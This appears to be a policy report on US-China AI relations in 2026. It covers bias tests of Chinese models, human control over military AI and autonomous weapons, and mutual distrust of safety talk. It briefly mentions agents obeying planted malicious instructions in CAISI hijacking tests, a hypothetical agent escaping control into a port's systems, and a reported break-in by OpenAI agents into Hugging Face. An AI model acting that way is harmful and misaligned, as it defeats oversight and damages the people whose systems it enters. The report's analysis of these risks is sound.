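In 2026, CAISI's published work on Chinese models moved from political questions to other subjects. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered abilities and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added safeguards and resistance to attack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered hacking. CAISI may have asked the political questions again without publishing the answers.

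Private testers took up the subject instead. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17 to 41 percent of the answers balanced. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. In an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions in five languages to Chinese, American and other models.

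| Test | Chinese models | Comparison or limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5% of English and 12% of Chinese answers | 2–3% for American models |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 7% of Party talking points in English and 26% in Chinese | About the same as DeepSeek R1-0528 in Chinese; very low in Spanish and Arabic |
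| Aleph Alpha's test, September 2026 | 17–41% of answers balanced | A wider measure, which also counts refusals and evasions |
| Ozerov, October 2026 | More favourable to China in Chinese than in English | American models show the same effect, but much more weakly |

Ozerov's results are the most mixed. When he asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations among those who had documented it. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Beijing's narratives, and some, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. Models generally became less favourable to China when he told them they were working for a US company. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused a political question and more often answered with the official position.

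That last result supports the China Media Project's argument that Chinese state propaganda is less about censorship than about "guiding public opinion". A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, whereas a fluent answer that gives the official position looks like any other answer.

The tests also depend on who decides what counts as bias. Ozerov's measure includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A Chinese official could fairly reply that this assumes the values in dispute. This objection is weaker against CAISI, which looked for inaccurate and misleading statements. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's protests in 2019, which is a factual failure under any political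 system.

US officials have hardly treated censorship in AI models as a human rights issue. NIST listed application developers, consumers and US national security as potentially at risk, and Lutnick presented the study as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". Neither mentioned users in China, who get the most censored answers and have the fewest alternatives.

### From "democratic values" to "American values"

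In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles, including that those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 told developers not to undermine democratic values. Biden also took up this theme. He convened summits for democracy, and his White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022.

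China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, but it has accepted the phrase "democratic values". In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's that kept the phrase. China could accept it because it calls its own system democratic. In December 2021, days before Biden's first summit for democracy, the Chinese government published a white paper on what it calls "whole-process people's democracy", a system in which the Communist Party leads and cannot be voted out.

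Beijing objects more strongly to using values to sort countries into groups. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines" to hold back other countries' AI. A G7 code or a chip alliance open only to like-minded countries divides countries this way, whereas a principle that all G20 members sign does not.

The Trump administration still refers to values but describes them differently. Its 2025 action plan promotes models founded on "American values". The three sentences on AI that both governments published in September 2026 mention neither human rights nor values. Beijing may find "American values" easier to accept, because the phrase does not imply a universal standard that China fails to meet.

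### Beijing's replies

When the Commerce Department blacklisted the 28 organisations in 2019, the Chinese foreign ministry denied the abuses and accused Washington of interfering in China's internal affairs. Chinese officials describe their campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. The denial is not credible, because the UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

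The appeal to non-interference is also weaker than it sounds. By ratifying UN treaties against racial discrimination and torture, China accepted that other states may ask how it treats its minorities. By Beijing's own reasoning about consent to international rules, questions about Xinjiang under those treaties are not interference, although American sanctions that no treaty authorises might be.

Chinese officials accuse the United States of double standards, calling it an "empire of hacking" and pointing to the Snowden disclosures. They could add Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them by face. Americans can answer that they have ways to correct abuses. In 2015, two years after Snowden's leak, a federal appeals court found the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records unlawful and Congress ended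 it. But those remedies mostly protect Americans, and a Brazilian whose email an American agency reads has little recourse. The Chinese charge is therefore largely fair on foreign surveillance, though it does not excuse mass detention in China.

Since September 2026, Beijing has also been able to cite the agreed phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". According to Guangming Online, Wang Yi said then that respect covers sovereignty, territorial integrity, each country's "choice of social system and development path", and the other side's core interests. He said fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Under these definitions, a new blacklisting over Xinjiang would be disrespectful, and a speech about Xinjiang might be too.

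### What a values clause does to a negotiation

Suppose the two governments were drafting a short text on testing frontier models, and an American official proposed adding that both would use AI "consistent with human rights and democratic values". The addition would not change any of the tests, but it would move the discussion from models to the Communist Party. A Chinese negotiator would have to ask why the phrase was there, and whether Washington would quote it the next time it blacklisted a Chinese company.

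China could also sign the text and interpret the clause in its own way, as it did in the G20. Members of Congress would then probably accuse the American side of helping Beijing pass off one-party rule as democracy. The clause would either prevent agreement on the text or become meaningless.

The Cold War gives Beijing a reason to avoid even nonbinding language on human rights. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted such language in return for Western recognition of Europe's borders. The act was not legally binding, and Moscow presumably expected to ignore its human rights commitments. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to demand that their governments honor those commitments.

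Leaving values out of the talks does political damage in Washington, though the damage seems to have been small in 2026. Before the Beijing summit, legislators in both parties urged Trump's officials to be careful, but the warnings Axios reported were not about values. The Democratic senator Chris Coons opposed giving China Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the Republican Jim Banks wrote of winning the AI race while managing security.

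The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a joint report on Chinese models in American business, dated the day after the Shenzhen meeting. The committees' chairmen warn that a company using a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". This is an argument about values, but the report's five main findings concern hidden use of Chinese models, low prices, copying from American models, dependence, and security, not human rights. An American negotiator at the end of 2026 would risk more trouble at home by making concessions on chips than by staying silent about Xinjiang.

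### Do differences over values block safety agreements?

The record mostly suggests that differences over human rights and democratic values don't prevent the United States and China from reaching agreements. On 11 October 2019, two days after the Xinjiang blacklisting took effect, Trump announced the outline of a trade deal with China. In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which mentions human rights but not democratic values. China later co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN, including its paragraph on human rights. The incident channel followed in 2026 without a clause on values, although China's political system had not changed.

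None of these texts required Beijing to change how it treats its citizens, so they do not show that a more demanding agreement would survive the same disagreement. Whether one would depends on what it covers.

The United States and China need very little agreement on political values to exchange incident alerts. If an AI agent in Shenzhen escaped human control and entered the control system of a port in California, engineers in both countries would want to stop it, even if they disagreed about democracy. It would be more difficult if Beijing later used the same channel to request the name of a user behind another incident, and that user was a Uighur activist in Virginia. American officials would have to consider why China wanted the name. Limiting the channel to technical warnings and leaving requests about people to the courts would avoid most of this problem.

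Security testing is similar. In 2025 CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Both governments can regard that as a defect. Less than a year later, CAISI tried publicly available hijacking attacks on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and none succeeded, although the model still resisted tailored attacks less well than closed American models did. The developers and tests differed, but a Chinese company had evidently improved security without a change in Chinese politics.

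The United States and China could accept each other's test results on hijacking, but not on political content, because they disagree about the right answers. If a model tells a student in Shanghai that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, an American evaluator would mark the answer as accurate, while a Chinese regulator would treat it as a breach of the rules that follow from cyber sovereignty.

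Rules on policing would need shared values even more. Both governments might agree that police should use facial recognition only for lawful purposes, but the Party controls the Chinese courts that decide what is lawful, so police in Xinjiang would say they had complied all along. A useful rule would have to forbid particular uses, such as software that flags people by ethnicity, and let someone outside the police check compliance. Beijing would regard these checks as interference, and American police forces would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

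## Human control and military AI

Washington and Beijing disagree about what police may do with AI, but both say that people should stay in control of it. They can agree on the phrase easily because it can refer to any of four commitments:

- Nuclear launch: a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
- The use of force: a person exercises control or judgement over what a weapon attacks.
- Military decisions that use AI: a person takes part when software helps to plan an operation or choose targets.
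- AI systems as such: people can supervise, correct and switch off any AI, civilian or military.

The commitments get broader down the list, but a government can accept a broad one without accepting the narrower ones. For example, an air force that can shut down every AI system it owns could still let a drone choose its own targets.

### Lima: the decision to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the first commitment in Lima in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to a White House transcript. An official Chinese summary included the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

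The Lima sentence covers only the decision to launch. A president could personally decide to launch because an AI system had wrongly warned him of incoming missiles, without breaking the promise. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, the United States had endorsed wider language on "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would include early warning. China did not endorse the Seoul document.

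The promise also required no concession from either leader, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision. For other military uses of AI, Biden and Xi stressed only the need to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" and did not mention human control.

### The declarations on military AI

The United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than fifty countries endorsed it, but China did not. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, train the people who operate it, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments mostly concern who is responsible for a system, and they don't require a person to approve each attack. An early version also included a sentence on nuclear decisions, but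 American officials removed it before other governments endorsed the declaration.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague the same year. The United States and China both endorsed its first call to action, which was very general. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States was one of about sixty countries that endorsed a "blueprint" calling for appropriate human involvement in military AI, including measures on human control over the use of force.

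At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States also declined to sign the joint declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Japan and Ukraine. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the declaration was the first REAIM outcome document that neither China nor the United States had endorsed.

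In the A Coruña text, REAIM asks countries to keep people legally responsible for what their systems do, and to share information on oversight only where national security allows. A government could sign the text without giving up any weapons, so its wording hardly explains the refusals to sign.

| Text | What people should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Military AI, through a chain of command | Led it | Did not endorse |
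| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Nuclear decisions and the information behind them; the use of force, to an "appropriate" degree | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | Military decisions that use AI: software should support human judgement | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military decisions, or perhaps only major operations | Claims an agreement | Has not confirmed it |
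| Chinese readout of Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | No position reported | Xi's proposal |

Lima is the only text in the table that both governments accepted, and its subject is the narrowest.

### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human involvement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) updated the 2012 rules for such weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of the weapons before the armed forces develop or use them. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense.

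American diplomats have long preferred "judgement" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgement before an attack, by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. A ship's automatic guns, for example, may have to shoot down a missile before a sailor can approve the shot. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross issued the day before the Shenzhen meeting, instead urged states to preserve "meaningful human control".

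China, unlike the United States, has proposed a category of weapon to ban. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on the subject, it called an autonomous weapon "unacceptable" if it had five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
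5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposal is usually read to mean that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. An off switch would therefore exempt it, as would software that distinguishes tanks from ambulances. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked indiscriminately, so the ban would restrict China very little. In 2018 Chinese diplomats also said that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development.

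China's paper calls a second group of weapons "acceptable". These may be highly autonomous, as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. In effect, China would ban very few weapons, and the United States would ban none but review many. Both approaches would allow the weapons that the two armed forces are most likely to build.

#### What Washington did in 2026

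In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum stresses the chain of command and accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An officer could meet that definition by watching a drone carry out an attack and grounding it afterward.

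A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could put American troops and allies at risk. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would apply if the new version limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The government had not published a new version by late September.

That month, at UN talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from a draft on autonomous weapons, including human review of targets that AI had selected. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays this from The Washington Post. Xinhua carried the same report, adding that each delegation had about ten lawyers and that Biden's directive contained provisions similar to the deleted ones. Xinhua had an obvious reason to publicise the story, and its article does not mention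 what China's own delegation did.

The UN talks on AI weapons resumed in November, in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. They ended on the 21st, the morning after Bessent described an agreement on human involvement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the countries promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Any single country could block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) blames both countries but writes that it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" on the last night. Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty.

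Washington can favour human involvement and oppose a treaty on it without contradicting itself. The deletion in September is harder to explain, because human review of targets is close to what Bessent said the two presidents wanted.

### Shenzhen: one agreement or two?

Bessent's wording changed from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and then to a third version, which AsiaOne also quotes: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The third is by far the weakest, because a general who ordered an invasion by ten thousand drones would satisfy it even if the drones then chose every target themselves.

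Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control seems to cover military AI, but control is different from involvement. A soldier who can switch off a drone controls it in one sense, even if he takes no part in choosing its target. An officer who approves a strike on a screen is involved, but he may have no real control if he cannot tell whether the software is right.

The two statements are compatible, but the evidence so far suggests they are separate. Neither government has published a joint text. The Xinhua readout reports agreement on an action plan for the wider relationship, so Chinese officials could have reported an agreement on AI in the same way but did not. Even if the presidents reached a private understanding, other officials would need to know which of Bessent's three versions Xi had accepted.

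A Chinese official could clear up much of this uncertainty by repeating one of Bessent's statements. Until then, the two countries' firmest commitment on human control remains the one they made in Lima, which doesn't cover conventional weapons.

### Why Washington wanted defence officials in the room

Under Biden, Washington wanted defence officials to discuss military AI because they know how the weapons work and who may fire them. If a Chinese naval drone turned sharply towards an American destroyer, the destroyer's captain would have to guess whether someone had ordered the turn or the software had malfunctioned. Officers could agree beforehand on signals or safe distances. Diplomats can draft a principle, but they do not command ships and usually cannot explain what a drone will do when it loses its radio link.

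Beijing has several reasons to be reluctant to discuss military AI, though it has never set them out together. It considers its armed forces weaker than America's and has traditionally relied on secrecy to make up some of the difference. Chinese strategists also suspect that rules for avoiding accidents make American patrols near China safer, and so more frequent. Washington justifies its chip controls partly by the military uses of AI, so a Chinese officer who described those uses would be supplying evidence for the controls.

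Beijing also treats military contacts as something it can withdraw. It cancelled several defence dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only after the Woodside summit. Any discussion of military AI in those channels would stop whenever Beijing suspended them. Talks are also difficult in practice because the defence ministry, which meets foreigners, doesn't command China's armed forces. They answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

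The reluctance may be easing. In September 2026 the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, though its announcement does not connect the memorandum with AI. At an event in Beijing on 30 June, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in China's army, argued that the two countries should lead in making rules for military AI instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). At the same event, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested that Washington and Beijing discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define. Retired officers and UN officials can speak more freely than serving officers, so these remarks are only modest evidence of what the Chinese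 armed forces would accept.

The US military is meanwhile moving towards more autonomous warfare. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

### A drone that selects its own target

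Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a stretch of coast for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it recognises. The enemy jams the drone's radio link after ten minutes, and an hour later the drone finds a radar and destroys it.

The Lima statement does not apply. Under the 2023 American directive, this is an autonomous weapon that could be lawful if senior officials had approved its design and the officer, who made his judgement an hour before the strike, had chosen the area and type of target with care.

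Under China's paper, the drone falls between the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories. It is not "unacceptable", because it attacks only radars and does not learn new abilities. But it isn't clearly "acceptable" either, because nobody could suspend it once the link was lost. Many real weapons would also fall between the two categories, since jamming is routine in war and is a main reason for making drones autonomous.

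Bessent's first version would forbid the strike if choosing the radar as a target counts as a military decision and the officer's launch order doesn't count as human involvement. His last version would allow it, because someone launched the operation. If Xi meant by human control that people must always be able to stop a system, the drone was out of human control for most of its flight.

### Software that ranks targets

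Suppose a program searches drone footage and intercepted calls and lists forty buildings as likely command posts, starting with the most likely. An officer has ten minutes to review the list, or fifteen seconds per building, and approves all forty.

A human took part in every decision, so the case satisfies even Bessent's strictest wording. The software is not an autonomous weapon by the American definition, and it doesn't fit China's five characteristics because a person intervenes each time. Yet in fifteen seconds, that person can do little more than confirm that the program has produced an answer. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's recommendations, especially after the machine has been right several times.

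This case is closer to current practice than the drone. The American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of the same Washington Post report. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many analysts could have worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

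In June 2026, Sputnik relayed a Western report on revised American targeting doctrine. The doctrine reportedly still has humans initiate actions but describes future systems in which AI would initiate them "under human control". Sputnik is a weak source on the Pentagon, but if the report is accurate, American officers could still describe attacks as "under human control" when AI initiates them.

The REAIM text from A Coruña deals with this case more directly than the others in the table. It calls for such software to "support, not replace" human judgement, and for governments to consider the operator's training and fatigue when deciding how much human involvement is appropriate. It sets no minimum time, but an investigator could use it to ask whether the officer had enough time and information to reject a target.

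## The suspicion that safety talk is a cover

The United States and China each have a fairly developed argument that the other uses talk of safety to get something else. Even if a Chinese official confirmed Bessent's account of Shenzhen, many people in Washington would doubt that Beijing meant it, and many in Beijing are just as doubtful about American warnings.

### The Chinese charge

State newspapers, researchers at government think tanks and columnists all make the Chinese argument, usually in pieces. Put together, it runs:

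1. When the American lead in a technology is small, Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails. When the lead is large, it relies on pressure.
2. The American lead in AI has become small.
3. The Americans who warn about AI's dangers also want tighter controls on China.
4. They want others to slow down while they keep going.
5. The main purpose of their warnings is therefore to hold China back.

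Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* attributes the claim about small and large leads to some Chinese observers. In July 2026, according to Asia Times, commentators applied it to the coming Washington summit, arguing that Trump had asked for AI talks because he feared China was getting the upper hand. The columnist Chen Xia also saw an electoral motive. He expected Trump to stay friendly until the midterm elections in early November and the policy of containment to show more clearly afterwards. The Commerce Department's new chip rule came about two weeks after the vote, which fits Chen's expectation, although reports of smuggling had given the department another reason to act.

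The link between warnings and controls was clearest on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that proposed slowing the development of frontier models and urged Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed for Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), predicted that no company would slow down.

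Chinese academics make a broader version of the charge. In People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argues that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to justify containment. Yet she and the other scholars in the article also call the misuse of AI models a danger to every country and want the two governments to work on it together. The foreign ministry was more guarded about Amodei's essay. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), its spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering" but did not accuse anyone of a hidden motive.

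### The evidence on American motives

Some Americans openly connect safety with staying ahead of China. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to use its AI Safety Institute to confront the threat from China's AI (House China Committee, 2025). In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. Former officials defended the revived talks partly as a way to learn about China's weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that many Americans see safety and advantage as parts of one policy.

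The charge fits the Trump administration less well. Trump dismissed Amodei's proposal within two days and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins". According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before the essay appeared, saying the Chinese would not pause. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that in July he had called being overtaken by China the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and lost jobs. Officials who say publicly that they want to win have little need for a cover, and they would presumably have welcomed a slowdown if it were Washington's scheme for containing China.

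The experts in Qi Xijia's article think that calling for a slowdown and refusing one both serve to contain China. But if both count as evidence of containment, it is hard to see what an American could say that would count against it.

American companies have also used China as an argument against safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the investor Marc Andreessen opposed AI safety regulation by presenting Chinese dominance as the greatest risk. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and found critics who suspect that people promote the idea of an AI cold war to avoid regulation. Some of these critics cite the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength shaped American policy. Others accept that some of the security worries are genuine.

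Much of the American alarm about AI stems from American companies, which would be an unlikely starting point for anyone inventing a danger to use against China. Khalid (2026) points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the July 2026 break-in, when nearly 700 OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the industry, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

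Company promises are weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever a model's abilities reached set danger thresholds. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that some Chinese commentators took this as proof that state priorities always override company ethics. But not all Chinese readers are cynical. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential Chinese WeChat account, had summarised an earlier essay by Amodei faithfully and with evident admiration.

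### The American charge

The fullest American version comes from Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. With some help from other critics, his argument is:

1. Beijing's main worry about AI is falling further behind the United States.
2. Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.
3. Nobody could verify a Chinese promise on AI, and Beijing has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments.
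4. Talks cost Beijing little and could bring looser chip controls, time for its companies to catch up, and influence over other countries.
5. Beijing therefore wants talks mainly for those benefits.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends talking only about safety while tightening export controls as far as possible, to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He believes that China would bargain seriously only once it feared American AI. His proposal is coherent, but it is close to what Chinese critics accuse Washington of doing, and a Chinese analyst could quote it as an admission.

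Americans of both parties share his distrust. Before the Beijing summit, the centre-left think tank Third Way wrote in *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* that Xi wanted to "extract" rather than make a fair deal. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) of the conservative Heritage Foundation called Beijing's appeal to "honor our words" ironic, given China's industrial espionage.

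The worry about influence draws on events in Shanghai in July 2026. In a speech there, Xi expressed China's ambition to lead in setting global AI standards, according to Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 just before the conference opened, and that by August the model ranked among the top three on one independent index. China can expect some goodwill from poorer countries if it offers them both a strong free model and a seat in its new organisation.

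### The evidence on Chinese motives

American sceptics often cite the 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi against hacking to steal company secrets. Andrew Lohn, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity, recalled the optimism of that period in testimony to a US congressional commission, *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), and said he hears less of it now. But he noted that the promise concerned theft for commercial gain, so later Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure may not have broken it. The episode is therefore a stronger reason to word agreements precisely than to avoid making them.

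China is racing. In December 2025 it set aside nearly $70 billion to subsidise its chip industry, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from a hawkish Washington think tank. Two months earlier Xi had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors. This supports McGuire's view of Beijing's priorities, but it doesn't show that China's safety concerns are insincere. If heavy spending were proof of bad faith, it would count even more against the United States, where companies may together spend a trillion dollars on data centres and computing in 2027, according to an estimate Kyle Chan gave in the Brookings podcast.

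Chinese speakers do change their emphasis with the audience. Days after the Washington summit, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, told the American magazine Newsweek that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). In December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Gao also wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, so he and Xie differed mostly on whether AI needs "brakes".

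Warnings to a Chinese audience are better evidence of sincerity, because they do little to impress Americans. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime. He was probably sincere about the threat to the regime, but it is less clear how much he worries about the dangers that concern American researchers.

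Those dangers appear more plainly in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, which came out within days of Amodei's essay. Beijing nevertheless rejected an American-led slowdown, but a government can believe in a risk and still refuse to let a rival decide how fast it develops AI. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia explained that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

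China's domestic measures vary in how much they prove:

- Binding rules. China's content rules for chatbots impose real costs on companies. They show that Beijing will restrain its AI industry for political reasons, and perhaps that it could do so for others.
- Company commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed voluntary commitments in Seoul in May 2024 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. They included a promise not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below a set threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies made a separate set of safety promises that December. Both sets are voluntary, and the American experience shows how easily a company can revise such a promise.
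- The safety association. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment trace the association to years of work by well-connected policy figures and to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Those scientists were worried years before the 2026 talks, so they did not adopt the concern for that occasion. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese researcher, has signed an international call to pause giant AI experiments. MIRI, a Californian institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, has its own reasons to look for Chinese allies, but readers can easily check that Zeng signed.

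The association's name is a small sign of its mixed purpose. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name, which the Carnegie Endowment also gives, puts development first and includes the term "research network". The association is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### Why words settle little: an illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. They are not estimates about either country.

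Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is sincere about AI safety. She also thinks that sincere states talk about safety 90% of the time and that insincere states do so 80% of the time, because talking takes little effort and makes a good impression. Then she hears a Chinese leader call for safe AI.

Out of 100 states like this, 30 would be sincere and 70 insincere. The speech would come from 27 of the sincere states and 56 of the insincere ones. Sincere states would therefore make up 27 of the 83 speakers, so her belief that the state is sincere rises only from 30% to about 33%.

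She would have learned more from silence. Only 3 sincere states and 14 insincere ones would say nothing, so silence would lower her belief that the state is sincere to about 18%. This helps explain why governments keep making speeches that convince nobody. Further speeches add little evidence, since officials tend to repeat an agreed line.

Now suppose China makes a sacrifice that 60% of sincere states would make but only 10% of insincere ones. Out of 100 states, 30 of them sincere, 18 sincere states and 7 insincere ones would make it, so her belief that China is sincere rises to 72%. A Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States.

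The act persuades her because insincere states rarely do it, since it works against their interests. If she thinks 40% of insincere states would do it for some other reason, such as money, her belief that the state is sincere rises only to 39%. Her starting point matters too. If she began at 5%, even the original act would raise her belief only to 24%.

### Costly acts and how a rival could misread them

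Both governments could take steps that would put them at some disadvantage. The table lists some of the more plausible ones, along with how a suspicious rival would probably explain each.

| Country | Costly act | What it would give up | Suspicious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Make its companies pass a safety review before releasing a model | Speed and sales | A way to keep the best models from China, or a first step towards demanding the same of Chinese companies |
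| United States | Tell China about flaws that an American model has found in Chinese networks | Possible ways in for American spies | A partial list that leaves out the most useful flaws |
| United States | Relax a chip control | Part of its lead | A trade concession, or a wish for revenue |
| China | Keep the weights of its best model private | Users and influence abroad | Hoarding, once foreigners have come to depend on Chinese models |
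| China | Slow down the training of a large model | Time in catching up | A shortage of chips |
| China | Punish a leading company for releasing a dangerous model | The strength of a national champion | Political control of a company that had become too independent |

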